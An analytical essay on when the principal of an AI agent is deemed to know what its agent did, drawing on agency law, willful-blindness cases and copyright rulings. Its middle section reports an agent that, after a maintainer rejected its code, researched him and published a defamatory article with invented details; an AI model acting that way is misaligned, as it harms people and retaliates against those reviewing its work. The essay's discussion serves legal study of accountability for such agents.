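# What the principal of an AI agent should be deemed to have known

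## What it means to be deemed to know

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment card, with little human review of each step. People and companies use these agents to publish text, answer messages and buy things. Sometimes the agents publish defamatory text or buy things that are unlawful to use. The injured person will usually seek redress from the agent's principal, the legal term for the person or company that a human or AI agent acts for. Many claims against a principal depend on what the principal knew, but when the agent is an AI, often no human knew the relevant facts.

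Long before there were AI agents, courts dealt with people who knew nothing, or claimed to know nothing. Courts excuse some of these people and deem others to know, which means treating them as having the knowledge for the purposes of the lawsuit, whether or not they had it. In *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent’s Knowledge?*, the agency-law scholar DeMott (2003) writes that one could call imputation, the rule that charges a principal with what its agent knows, a "quintessential legal fiction". She does not mean this as a fatal objection. People recognize the fiction as a way of assigning responsibility, so nobody comes away believing that the principal really had the agent's thoughts. The dispute over AI agents is about when it is fair and useful to assign responsibility this way. Positions range from requiring that the principal was actually aware, or deliberately avoided becoming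 aware, to holding it responsible whatever it knew.

### Why courts ask what someone knew

Knowledge is often part of the definition of a wrong. Someone who takes in stolen goods without knowing they are stolen has not committed the crime of receiving them. In a slightly simplified version of DeMott's civil example, a seller tells a buyer that a painting is a Vermeer when it is a skillful forgery. If the seller knew, that is fraud, and the buyer may be able to claim punitive damages on top of compensation for the loss. If the seller honestly believed it was a Vermeer, there is no fraud and the buyer cannot claim punitive damages. The buyer can still sue for breach of warranty, because the painting is not what the seller promised, and the seller's state of mind is irrelevant to that claim.

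Knowledge can also deprive someone of a defense. A person who buys land can often keep it free of someone else's unrecorded claim, but not if the buyer knew about the claim. US copyright law protects a company that hosts users' uploads from damages for the users' infringements, but the company loses that protection if it knows that a particular upload infringes and leaves it up.

Knowledge can also increase the damages for a wrong that requires no knowledge. Copyright infringement is the standard example. A person who copies a protected photograph is liable even after sincerely concluding that it was free to use. Under the US Copyright Act, the owner of a registered work can choose statutory damages, which do not depend on proof of loss. The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court may award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and as little as $200 if the infringer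 "was not aware and had no reason to believe" that the act was an infringement. For twenty photographs, the total could be anywhere from $4,000 to $3 million, and most of that difference depends on what the court finds about the infringer's state of mind.

### The ladder from awareness to strict liability

Lawyers tend to rank the several positions between knowing and not knowing. The best-known list comes from an English case, *Baden v Société Générale* (1983). The liquidators of some investment funds sued a French bank that had followed a customer's instructions to transfer about $4 million from a trust account to Panama, arguing that it had knowingly helped in a breach of trust. The bank won, but the case is famous for the five grades of knowledge that the judge, Peter Gibson, used. In each example below, a customer who is stealing money from a pension fund asks a bank clerk to send it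 abroad.

| Grade in *Baden* | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Actual knowledge | The customer tells the clerk that he is stealing the money. |
| Willfully shutting one's eyes to the obvious | The clerk is all but certain of the theft and hands back, unopened, the folder that would confirm it. |
| Willfully and recklessly failing to make the inquiries that an honest and reasonable person would make | The clerk suspects theft, thinks about phoning the fund, and decides not to risk losing the customer. |
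| Knowing circumstances that would indicate the facts to an honest and reasonable person | The clerk sees that the account belongs to a pension fund and that the payment is for the customer's yacht, and draws no conclusion. |
| Knowing circumstances that would put an honest and reasonable person on inquiry | The clerk notices that the fund is sending its whole balance to a week-old foreign account, which could be innocent, and asks nothing. |

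American lawyers use different words for similar grades. Shutting one's eyes corresponds to willful blindness, which requires believing that the fact is highly probable and making a deliberate effort not to confirm it. The clerk who decides against the phone call is close to recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk, even if the person doesn't think the bad fact is likely. The clerk who fails to put the fund and the yacht together had "reason to know", meaning that a reasonable person would have inferred the further fact from the facts in hand. Both that clerk and the one who never wonders about the week-old account may be honest but slow, so lawyers usually class these bottom two grades as constructive knowledge, which a court attributes to people because they should have found out.

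"Should have known", as US courts use it in negligence cases, reaches further than anything in the table. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, distinguishes it from "reason to know", which involves no duty to investigate. "Should know" covers whatever a reasonably careful person would have discovered while carrying out a duty owed to someone else. If the bank owed the fund a confirming phone call on every large transfer, a clerk who skipped the call should have known of the theft even if the clerk saw nothing suspicious. Strict liability goes a step further, requiring neither knowledge nor carelessness, and already applies to copyright infringement.

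English judges have become less enthusiastic about the *Baden* list. In *Royal Brunei Airlines v Tan* (1995), the Privy Council made dishonesty the test for people who assist in a breach of trust, and Lord Nicholls wrote that the scale was "best forgotten" in this context. The boundaries between the grades are indeed unclear, and people could have long, pointless arguments over which of two neighboring grades fits a banker, but the list is still one of the best summaries of the possibilities.

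The five grades are also hard to apply to AI agents, because each one, even the weakest, starts from something a person noticed. The clerk who asks nothing still saw the strange transfer. If an AI agent handles the transfer and the strange fact appears only in records that nobody opens, none of the grades fits anyone, unless someone at the bank had other grounds for suspicion. A court could treat the records as if a person had read them, ask whether the bank should have had someone read them, which is the negligence question, or make the bank pay regardless. If it does none of these, the bank is not liable.

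### Paying victims and punishing wrongdoers

Which of those answers is right depends partly on the purpose of the case. In a suit for compensation, the loss has already happened and somebody will bear it. If the choice is between a blameless victim and a company that started the harmful process for profit, it is not very harsh to make the company pay, even though it was ignorant. The company can insure against such losses and include the cost in its prices. Employers already pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, however careful the employer was.

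A criminal conviction, unlike a civil judgment, can mean prison and marks the person as a wrongdoer. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff needs only to show that something is more likely than not. Some offenses carry strict liability, but these are mostly regulatory, with modest penalties. Serious crimes usually require at least that defendants were aware of the facts that made their conduct wrong. In *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that carelessness about how others would read Facebook posts was not enough to convict their author of making threats, and it reversed the conviction because the jury had only had to find that a reasonable person would take the posts as threats.

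One can consistently think that a company should pay damages for what its AI agent bought and that no one at the company should face prosecution for it. Arguments about deemed knowledge go wrong when they use a criminal case to settle a civil question, or the reverse. Some civil remedies, such as punitive damages and the higher tier of copyright damages, are partly meant to punish, which is a reason to require something closer to real awareness before awarding them.

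Some statutes also apply in both criminal and civil cases. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, allows both prosecutions and private suits. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, under the act, and the outcome bears directly on who is responsible for an agent.

### A tool, not a person

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model receives the goal and a description of the situation, and produces the next action, such as a search, a message or a payment. Ordinary software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends or someone stops it. The principal may see only the first instruction and the final result. The rest goes into the log, if there is one. The log is the stored record of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, messages and actions.

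Perplexity's agent, the Assistant in its Comet browser, shops in this way. Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their direction, without identifying itself as an AI agent and in violation of Amazon's terms of service (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw it out on August 4. Its central finding was that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and a tool is not a "whoever", so the customer was the person using Amazon's computers. The law firm ZwillGen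 adds that the agent could not form the intent the statute requires, since it is not a person under the statute. The court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Although Amazon sought only civil relief, the panel worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using agents.

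The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing a legal regime for AI agents or deciding whether Perplexity could escape liability in other contexts, including tort claims. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and hosts the blog on which McCarthy wrote, commented that a software provider that steers its users' activity enough might still become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows how much steering that would take. He also asked where the decision leaves users, since Amazon can sue the customer if the customer is the one who acts.

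There is little doubt that responsibility for an AI agent's acts must fall on a person or a company, because the agent has no legal personality and cannot own property, be sued or be convicted. The obvious candidate is the principal, who is usually also the deployer who set the agent to work. California now bars the principal from arguing in defense that the machine acted by itself. None of this settles what the principal knew. If anything, the Ninth Circuit's language makes that question harder, because it is unclear whether a tool can know something that a court could then attribute to its user.

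### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Two cases, one of them real, make useful tests for any answer. The real one involves Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Like many such projects, matplotlib had received a flood of poor AI-written contributions, and it now requires that any new code have a human behind it who can show they understand the changes. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a change. The account was an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers. Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. He later explained that he had also set that task aside to give new human programmers an easy start.

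The agent responded by publishing an article about him on its own blog. Shambaugh (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his record of contributions for signs of hypocrisy and looked up personal information about him. The article attributed his decision to insecurity and prejudice, and it presented invented details as fact. Activity records that Shambaugh assembled with a reader's help show that the account worked day and night for 59 hours and that the article appeared eight hours in. Some readers believed the article, and about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. The agent later posted an apology, but the article stayed up.

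The agent's operator later came forward anonymously in a statement that Shambaugh reproduced, also available in the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open source scientific software. The agent was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had it set up scheduled reminders for nearly everything, including checking for mentions of its name and replying to them, and told it to blog often so that they could read the blog instead of handling messages. When the agent reported a comment from someone, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator described their supervision as "five to ten word replies", and said they had neither ordered the attack nor reviewed it before it was posted.

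The agent's character came from a text file called SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", along with a rule against being "an asshole". OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to rewrite it, and the operator did not know when those two lines were added or changed. The operator had also rotated among AI models from several providers, so that no one company had a complete view of the agent's activity. No developer was therefore in a position to notice what the operator missed.

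After the article appeared, the agent told the operator about the negative feedback. The operator replied, "you should act more professional", then let the agent run for six more days without explaining why. *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, published by the news site The Decoder, quotes the operator's eventual apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

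All of this rests on the word of an unidentified person with a motive to play down their part. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5 percent that there was no agent at all, only a human pretending. On those odds, a plaintiff who had to prove that the operator knew of the article in advance would lose, even under the civil standard. In an interview with Weiss in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said that finding the operator would mean subpoenaing GitHub, which hosts the code, then Google for the owner of the email address, and perhaps more companies after that. He also told Weiss that he did not consider the article libelous, because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging, although he had called it defamatory on his blog. To use the case as a test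 of knowledge rules, we therefore have to assume that something false in the article was defamatory.

On that assumption, the operator's position is weaker after publication than before it. Before publication, the operator did not know about the article, but did know that an agent with a combative character was publishing on its own and had orders not to ask. It is debatable whether that amounts to "circumstances" in the *Baden* sense, since it looks more like a general risk than a clue to a particular wrong. After publication, the agent reported an angry reaction to an exchange in which it had linked to its blog, which was where the operator had planned to monitor it. If the operator read the article that day, they had actual knowledge for most of a week. If they did not, they still had every reason to read it, which meets at least the weakest of the five grades of knowledge.

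### The purchase of 500 images

The other case is hypothetical. A retailer's AI purchasing agent buys 500 images for an advertising campaign, dividing the work among other AI agents, called sub-agents. One sub-agent notes complaints that the seller took its pictures without consent, and another pays the seller. The log records both the note and the payment, but no human reads it, and some of the images turn out to be unlawful.

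Here the retailer is in almost the opposite position to Shambaugh's operator. Nobody gave the agent a belligerent character or told it not to ask questions, and buying stock photographs is routine business. But the warning was specific and written, and it was in the retailer's own records before the payment. If two human employees had done the same things, few people would accept "nobody here knew" as an answer, at least from the employee who wrote the note.

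Complaints are not proof, so a human buyer who had read them would not have known that the pictures were unlawful. She would have had grounds to ask the seller some questions or, if the complaints were numerous and detailed, to conclude that the pictures were unlawful. So even a court that treated the head of marketing as having read every line of the log would place her knowledge in the bottom two grades in the table. That may be plenty for a damages claim, but it is very little for a prosecution.

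The facts also leave open why the images are unlawful, and the legal effect of the retailer's knowledge depends on the reason. If the seller copied other people's photographs, the retailer infringes copyright by using them whatever it knew, and its knowledge affects the size of the award. If the seller photographed people who never agreed to appear in advertising, the claim may fall under a law like New York's, where a person can recover damages from a business that uses their picture in an advertisement without written consent. The victim need not prove knowledge to get compensation there either, but a jury may add exemplary (punitive) damages only if the business used the picture "knowingly". If some of the pictures were of a kind that it is a crime to possess, such as sexual images of children, whether anyone had committed the crime would depend on what they knew.

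## The view that only awareness or deliberate avoidance counts

On the narrowest view of deemed knowledge, nobody at the retailer in that last example is a criminal unless some human there was aware of what the pictures showed, or thought it very likely and deliberately avoided finding out. The sub-agent's note in the log does not establish knowledge by itself, because neither the log nor the sub-agent is a person who can be aware of things. People who hold this view object to a court finding that a company "knew" something when no one there did. They can still accept making the retailer pay for using someone else's photographs, because that claim does not depend on knowledge.

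This view is close to the standard position for individuals facing prosecution. Some defenders would extend it to civil claims that require knowledge and to punitive remedies.

### Why insist on a guilty mind

The basic argument is about blame. In *United States v. Roberto Macias* (2015), Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit gave the example of a stranger who asks you to help carry a box to a house across the street. You agree, not knowing that the box contains cocaine. You have helped to distribute drugs, but "a total dupe is not a conspirator". Someone who asks software for stock photographs and gets contraband seems to be a similar kind of dupe. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers on crimes involving generative AI, most ordinary criminal statutes require that defendants knew the facts that made their conduct criminal, but not that they knew it was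 illegal.

People also need fair notice of what the law forbids. A shopkeeper can obey a law against knowingly buying stolen goods by paying attention to what she knows. If the law treats her as knowing whatever a program wrote in a file she hasn't read, she can be sure of obeying it only by reading every file or no longer using the program. She might accept occasional damages as a business expense, but she can't insure against a prison sentence.

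The argument that matters most for AI agents is that general awareness of a danger is not knowledge of a particular wrong. Anyone who has used an agent for a week has seen it do something nobody asked for. If that counted as knowledge, every deployer would be deemed to have known in advance of every wrong its agent later committed, and the word "knowingly" in a statute would no longer separate guilty deployers from innocent ones.

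Prosecutors have mostly accepted this point for other technologies. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, they found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that the law should not generally blame developers of neutral tools for what others do with them if the developers have no criminal intent. He was speaking about digital assets, but he added that the law is "technology neutral".

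Even specific warnings may not be enough to make a company criminally liable when the wrongdoer is someone else. In 2014 prosecutors charged FedEx with drug offenses, alleging that it had kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after several warnings from federal agencies and Congress. They dropped the case four days into the trial. A jury did convict three managers of Backpage, a classified advertising site whose staff had edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached customers on getting past the site's own rules. Just Security attributes the difference to Backpage having shaped its service around the crime, while FedEx treated the pharmacies like any other customer. Both cases required proof of intent to help someone else commit a crime, which is harder to prove than knowledge, so they are an imperfect guide to cases where a person's own agent committed the act.

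### How looking away became a kind of knowledge

People could easily evade a rule that counted only awareness by deliberately avoiding the facts, and English judges were already dealing with people who did this in the 1860s. In a much-cited American case, the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger in a Tijuana bar asked Jewell and a friend if they wanted to buy marijuana, then offered $100 for driving a car over the border. Jewell drove the car, which had 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment between the trunk and the rear seat. He testified that he hadn't known about the drugs, and there was evidence that he had noticed the compartment and chosen not to investigate.

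The court upheld his conviction by nine votes to four. The majority thought that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge were "equally culpable", and that in ordinary speech people "know" many things they are less than certain of. They also worried that couriers would exploit any other rule.

Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, wrote the dissent. He was willing to count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, but the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding it, as long as Jewell was ignorant because of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. Kennedy gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package on vacation in Mexico. The child may decide to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it probably contains drugs. The court's current model instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, requires jurors to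 find both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance. They must acquit anyone who truly believed there were no drugs, or who was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

Lawyers call these "ostrich" instructions, and their main danger is that juries will use them to convict people for being careless. Posner addressed this danger in the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Giovanetti* (1990). Nicholas Janis had rented out a house near Chicago that was then used to take illegal bets by phone. The house was just off his route to work, and the government argued that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on. Posner replied that not doing so showed only a lack of curiosity. Janis would have been an ostrich if the house had been on his usual route and he had changed routes for fear of what he would see. But he had done nothing to keep himself from learning the truth,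 and the court ordered a new trial.

*Macias* distinguishes failing to ask from refusing to be told. Macias moved money to Mexico for a drug cartel and said he had assumed it came from smuggling people. The court threw out his drug conspiracy conviction because nobody had shown that he avoided learning otherwise, and he had no duty to ask. But Posner wrote that if a cartel member had offered to tell Macias what they were smuggling and he had answered "I don't want to know", that would have been ostrich behavior.

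The U.S. Supreme Court defined deliberate avoidance of knowledge in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). SEB, a French company, had a US patent on a deep fryer with a cool exterior. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one in Hong Kong that had no US patent markings and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him that the design was a copy. He didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company, Sunbeam. SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing Sunbeam to infringe, which requires knowledge of the infringement. There was no direct evidence that anyone at Pentalpha had known of the patent before SEB sued Sunbeam.

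The Court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha on the ground of willful blindness, which it said has two requirements:

1. The defendant must "subjectively believe" that the fact is highly probable.
2. The defendant must have done something deliberate to avoid finding out.

The word "subjectively" means that the test is what the defendant actually believed, however unreasonable the belief. Justice Alito wrote that the two requirements make willful blindness harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. A buyer who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a supplier is a thief may be reckless to go ahead, but 10 percent is not a high probability. Alito rejected the lower court's standard, "deliberate indifference to a known risk", because a known risk may be small and an indifferent person needn't make any effort to stay ignorant. Pentalpha had made an effort by keeping information from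 the lawyer, and Alito could think of no reason for that except to be able to deny knowledge later.

Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, dissented alone. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and he argued that if Congress requires knowledge, judges shouldn't add other states of mind just because they seem equally bad. He also doubted that they always are, asking whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as culpable as one who knowingly puts on false testimony. His position is the strictest form of the view, but it would probably help few defendants, since he accepted that juries can often infer actual knowledge from the same evidence.

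English law has a similar doctrine called blind-eye knowledge, after Admiral Nelson, who put his telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd* (2001). After a fire on a ship called the *Star Sea*, the insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had turned a blind eye to a defect in the ship and to the master's incompetence. The insurers lost because nobody whose state of mind counted as the owners' had suspected either problem. Lord Scott described the test as suspicion combined with a decision not to confirm it. He added that the suspicion must be firmly grounded and about specific facts, since otherwise gross negligence would count as knowledge. English courts still use the test. Rosling King's *Dispute Resolution Case Law Update* (2019) describes the Court of Appeal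 applying it to people accused of helping in a breach of trust, and the Court of Appeal's *Lakatamia Shipping Co Ltd v Nobu Su* (2025) includes Lord Denning's older version of it in its account of the law on conspiracy.

The English test is probably easier to meet than the American one. It requires a well-grounded suspicion, which may fall short of belief in a high probability, and a decision not to look, without any further act such as changing one's route to work. Under English law, a deployer who has good reason to suspect a particular seller and decides not to open the log has blind-eye knowledge. Posner, applying the American test, would have asked what else the deployer had done to avoid finding out.

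### Knowing about a particular wrong

If the test is belief in a high probability, it matters a great deal which fact must be probable. Two decisions by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, show how demanding judges can be about which fact qualifies.

In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), Tiffany claimed that eBay was helping sellers of fake Tiffany jewelry. Tiffany had made test purchases and concluded that nearly three-quarters of the items were counterfeit. The trial judge criticized the method but agreed that a significant portion of the silver jewelry was fake and that eBay knew about the general problem. The appeals court still ruled for eBay on this claim, because a marketplace is liable only if it has some knowledge of which particular listings are counterfeit, and eBay promptly took down the listings that Tiffany reported. But the judges warned that a company with reason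 to suspect its users of selling fakes may not deliberately avoid learning about particular sales.

*Viacom v. YouTube* (2012) concerned the copyright law that protects websites from liability for what their users upload. YouTube's staff had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of streams contained copyrighted material. That estimate did not remove YouTube's protection, because both of the statute's tests, actual knowledge and awareness of facts that make an infringement apparent, concern specific infringements. But the appeals court revived the lawsuit because internal emails suggested that some employees had known about particular clips. It also held that willful blindness to specific infringements could count as knowledge of them. YouTube won again in the trial court the next year, and the companies later settled.

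The specificity rule demands more here than the high-probability test would alone. If three-quarters of the "Tiffany" listings were fake, then any one listing was probably fake, and a buyer who knew the figure would have had good reason to believe so. The court still refused to treat a statistic about a class of listings as knowledge about each member of it. This seems sensible for a marketplace, which would otherwise have to remove the genuine listings along with the fakes, but it is less obviously right for a buyer, who can shop elsewhere.

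In March 2026, the Supreme Court went further in *Cox v. Sony*. Record companies had hired a firm to trace illegal music sharing to particular internet connections, and in about two years the firm sent the internet provider Cox 163,148 notices about its subscribers. Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Court reversed because a provider is liable for users' infringements only if it induced them or offered a service tailored to infringement, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). In a passage quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the Court described "mere knowledge that a service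 will be used to infringe" as insufficient, so Cox would have won even if its knowledge had been undisputed.

Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's rule. In an opinion quoted in Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026), Sotomayor wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability" and that Cox lacked the necessary intent on these facts. She would have left more room for liability based on fault. The decision may also matter outside copyright. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, predicts that defendants in trademark cases will try to use it.

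A deployer whose agent bought pirated pictures probably can't rely on *Cox*. Cox's subscribers were strangers acting for themselves, and Cox did not choose the songs, pay for them or listen to them. The deployer sets the agent's goal, supplies the money and keeps the pictures. If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held for computer-access law in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, then the person who used it copied the pictures and is liable even without any knowledge. The U.S. Supreme Court also noted that Cox could match an internet address to an account but could not tell which individual was using it, while a deployer with a log can often trace a purchase step by step. *Cox* is more useful to the developer that supplies the same agent to thousands of customers.

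### A statute about what intermediaries will do

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids bribing foreign officials, is a better match for AI agents because it deals with people who act through someone they have chosen and paid. Companies usually pay bribes through a local consultant, so the act also forbids paying any person "while knowing" that some of the money will go to an official. Under the act, a person knows that a circumstance exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe that it doesn't.

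The history of this wording supports the narrow view. The original 1977 act also covered people who had "reason to know" what their intermediary would do. Businesses complained that they couldn't tell how much checking was enough, and in 1988 Congress replaced that looser standard with the high-probability definition, which is close to willful blindness. Unlike the *Global-Tech* test, though, the definition doesn't separately require deliberate acts to avoid the truth.

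*United States v. Kozeny* is the best-known example, and Simons (2022), a survey of willful blindness, lists it alongside prosecutions for environmental crime and unpaid child support. Viktor Kozeny, a promoter, planned to buy Azerbaijan's state oil company when the government privatized it, and promised Azerbaijani officials a large share of the profits. Frederic Bourke invested about $8 million. Prosecutors charged Bourke with conspiring to violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, and he said he hadn't known about the bribes. There was evidence that he knew how corrupt Azerbaijan was and knew Kozeny's reputation, that he had worried about bribery in a recorded call with lawyers and another investor, and that he had helped set up separate American companies that could shield investors like him from liability. The jury convicted him in 2009, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in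 2011, approving the jury instruction on conscious avoidance.

Bourke needed to be aware of a high probability that this venture involved bribes, but he didn't need to know which official would get how much. For the principal of an AI agent, the equivalent would be a belief about the task at hand, narrower than "agents sometimes misbehave" and broader than "this agent will buy image number 312 from a thief".

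### What the deployer must have believed

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to get two thousand five-star reviews by Friday for a kettle that nobody has bought yet. She doesn't know which reviews the agent will write or where it will post them, but she surely believes that they will be fake. Her instruction makes the wrong highly probable, and no sensible version of the specificity rule would excuse her. If she instead tells the agent to ask past customers for reviews and it invents some, she doesn't have that belief.

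Requests that are risky but not dishonest are harder cases. If a buyer thinks that 1 percent of the pictures on a large stock site are unlawful, and the buyer's agent picks 500 at random, the buyer can be about 99 percent sure (1 − 0.99^500) that at least one of them is unlawful. Yet any given picture is 99 percent likely to be lawful. Courts following *Tiffany* would say that this buyer knows of no particular infringement. That has to be the right answer for criminal purposes, because otherwise anyone who did enough lawful business would eventually become a criminal.

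A Swiss art project came close to testing this. In 2014 the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, built the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that spent up to $100 in bitcoin each week on a randomly chosen item from a darknet market that did much of its business in drugs. The items went straight to a gallery in St. Gallen, which displayed them. They included a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a scan of a Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

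If a fifth of the listings the bot could afford were for illegal drugs, it had a 20 percent chance of buying drugs in any one week and about a 93 percent chance (1 − 0.8^12) of buying them at least once in twelve weeks. Under the *Global-Tech* standard, the artists could have believed that a drug purchase was highly probable during the show, though not in any given week. This is more damning than the stock-photo case because the artists picked a market known for contraband, and random buying was the point of the work.

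The police seized the exhibits in January 2015, the morning after the show closed. Three months later the prosecutor dropped the case and returned everything except the ecstasy, which the authorities destroyed. The prosecutor's reason was that the public interest in the questions raised by the work justified displaying the drugs, so the decision doesn't prove that nobody is responsible for what a bot buys, though people sometimes cite it that way. The artists had never claimed ignorance. Smoljo told *The Guardian* that they were responsible for whatever the bot did, since they had run the code. By the time the pills were on display, the artists knew they had them.

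### Which choices count as avoidance

A deployer can avoid knowledge by changing an AI agent's settings, much as a person who hires a human go-between can avoid it by staying out of the room. No court seems to have decided whether a choice like this is willful blindness, but older cases suggest some answers, both for a deployer who already thinks a particular wrong is highly probable and for one who doesn't.

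| Choice | Looks like avoidance | Looks innocent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching off the log | The deployer does it the day after a credible complaint about a seller. | The log was off by default and the deployer never noticed the setting. |
| Muting alerts | The deployer mutes only the alerts about stolen goods, after several proved correct. | The agent sends hundreds of alerts a day and most are false. |
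| Telling the agent not to report | "Find me the cheapest supplier and leave out anything about where the goods come from." | "Only message me if you can't finish." |
| Leaving the log unread | The deployer always reads the log, except for purchases from one dubious seller. | The deployer has never read any log. |

In each row, the act is nearly the same in both columns, but the deployer's belief at the time differs. The order of events therefore matters a lot, because a setting chosen at installation, before anyone suspected anything, is hard to describe as an attempt to avoid confirming a suspicion.

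Unread logs will be the most common case, and the precedents point to different answers. On *Giovannetti*'s reasoning, failing to open a log is like failing to drive past the house. But in *Pabey*, a politician used city money and workers to renovate a house, and the court counted it against him that he avoided looking at receipts the workers left there in an envelope, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Pabey* (2011). The Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Tantchev* (2019) describes a shipper of stolen cars who said he had never looked inside the containers his customers packed. The court allowed the ostrich instruction because someone with his years of experience in shipping must have suppressed his normal curiosity. An experienced purchasing manager who never reads what the agent writes about sellers might face the same instruction if there were other signs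 that something was wrong.

It is also unclear how much the deployer's motive matters. Companies have good reasons to keep less information, such as protecting customers' privacy or saving money on storage. In *Manifest Shipping*, Lord Clyde wrote that blind-eye knowledge requires "a conscious reason for blinding the eye", which seems to protect a company that deletes logs purely for privacy. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, doesn't require prosecutors to prove that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defense. A deployer who thought a wrong was highly probable and switched off the log anyway, citing privacy, might persuade a jury but couldn't be sure of doing so.

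### The deployer who never thinks about the risk

One objection to this view is that it favors companies that don't think about what their agents might do. Willful blindness requires a belief that some wrong is highly probable, which a company may form if it commissions a study of the risks but can't form if it never considers them, however easy the check it skipped would have been. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a case in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it. The user had no criminal intent and the agent can't have any, so there may be nobody to convict. Krook proposes filling this gap with offenses based on intent, recklessness or, for commonly known risks, strict liability.

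Defenders of the narrow view can reasonably reply that someone who never thought about a risk is less to blame than someone who thought about it and looked away, and that criminal courts should be able to distinguish the two. Thoughtless people can still be held liable in other ways. Victims can sue for negligence, copyright owners don't need to prove fault at all, and legislatures can write "recklessly" or "should have known" into a statute. Defenders reject judges reading these weaker standards into the word "knowingly". A deployer who is thoughtless at first may also not stay innocent once people complain. In *People v. Knoller*, a woman's two huge dogs killed a neighbor after she had received repeated warnings and there had been about thirty threatening incidents. The California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering someone's life was enough for implied malice, which in that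 state supports a murder conviction. An operator who kept running an agent after thirty threatening incidents could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger.

This reply works better for people than for companies. A company routinely decides who receives which reports, and nobody has to suspect anything at the time. An engineer might route the agent's warnings to an unread mailbox in January, and in June a buyer might have doubts about a seller but no access to the warnings. Under *Global-Tech* neither is willfully blind, because the engineer suspected nothing when rerouting the warnings and the buyer did nothing to avoid them. Defenders of the narrow view won't combine the engineer's conduct with the buyer's doubts, so a company could escape a finding of willful blindness by accident or by design.

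The reply also depends on the victim having another claim. Victims often do, but where a civil claim itself requires knowledge, the victim of a thoughtless company may get nothing. That the thoughtless are less to blame is a good reason for leniency in criminal court, but a much weaker reason for making a blameless victim bear the loss.

### The verdict on the two test cases

The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh says they did not know about the article before the agent published it. The operator came closest to deliberate avoidance by habitually answering "you respond, dont ask me" when the agent reported a comment. That resembles the "I don't want to know" that Posner had in mind in *Macias*, but deliberate avoidance also requires that the operator already thought a defamatory article highly probable. There is no sign of that, and instructions to be stubborn and champion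 free speech don't prove it. A court might call the setup reckless, but this view requires more than recklessness.

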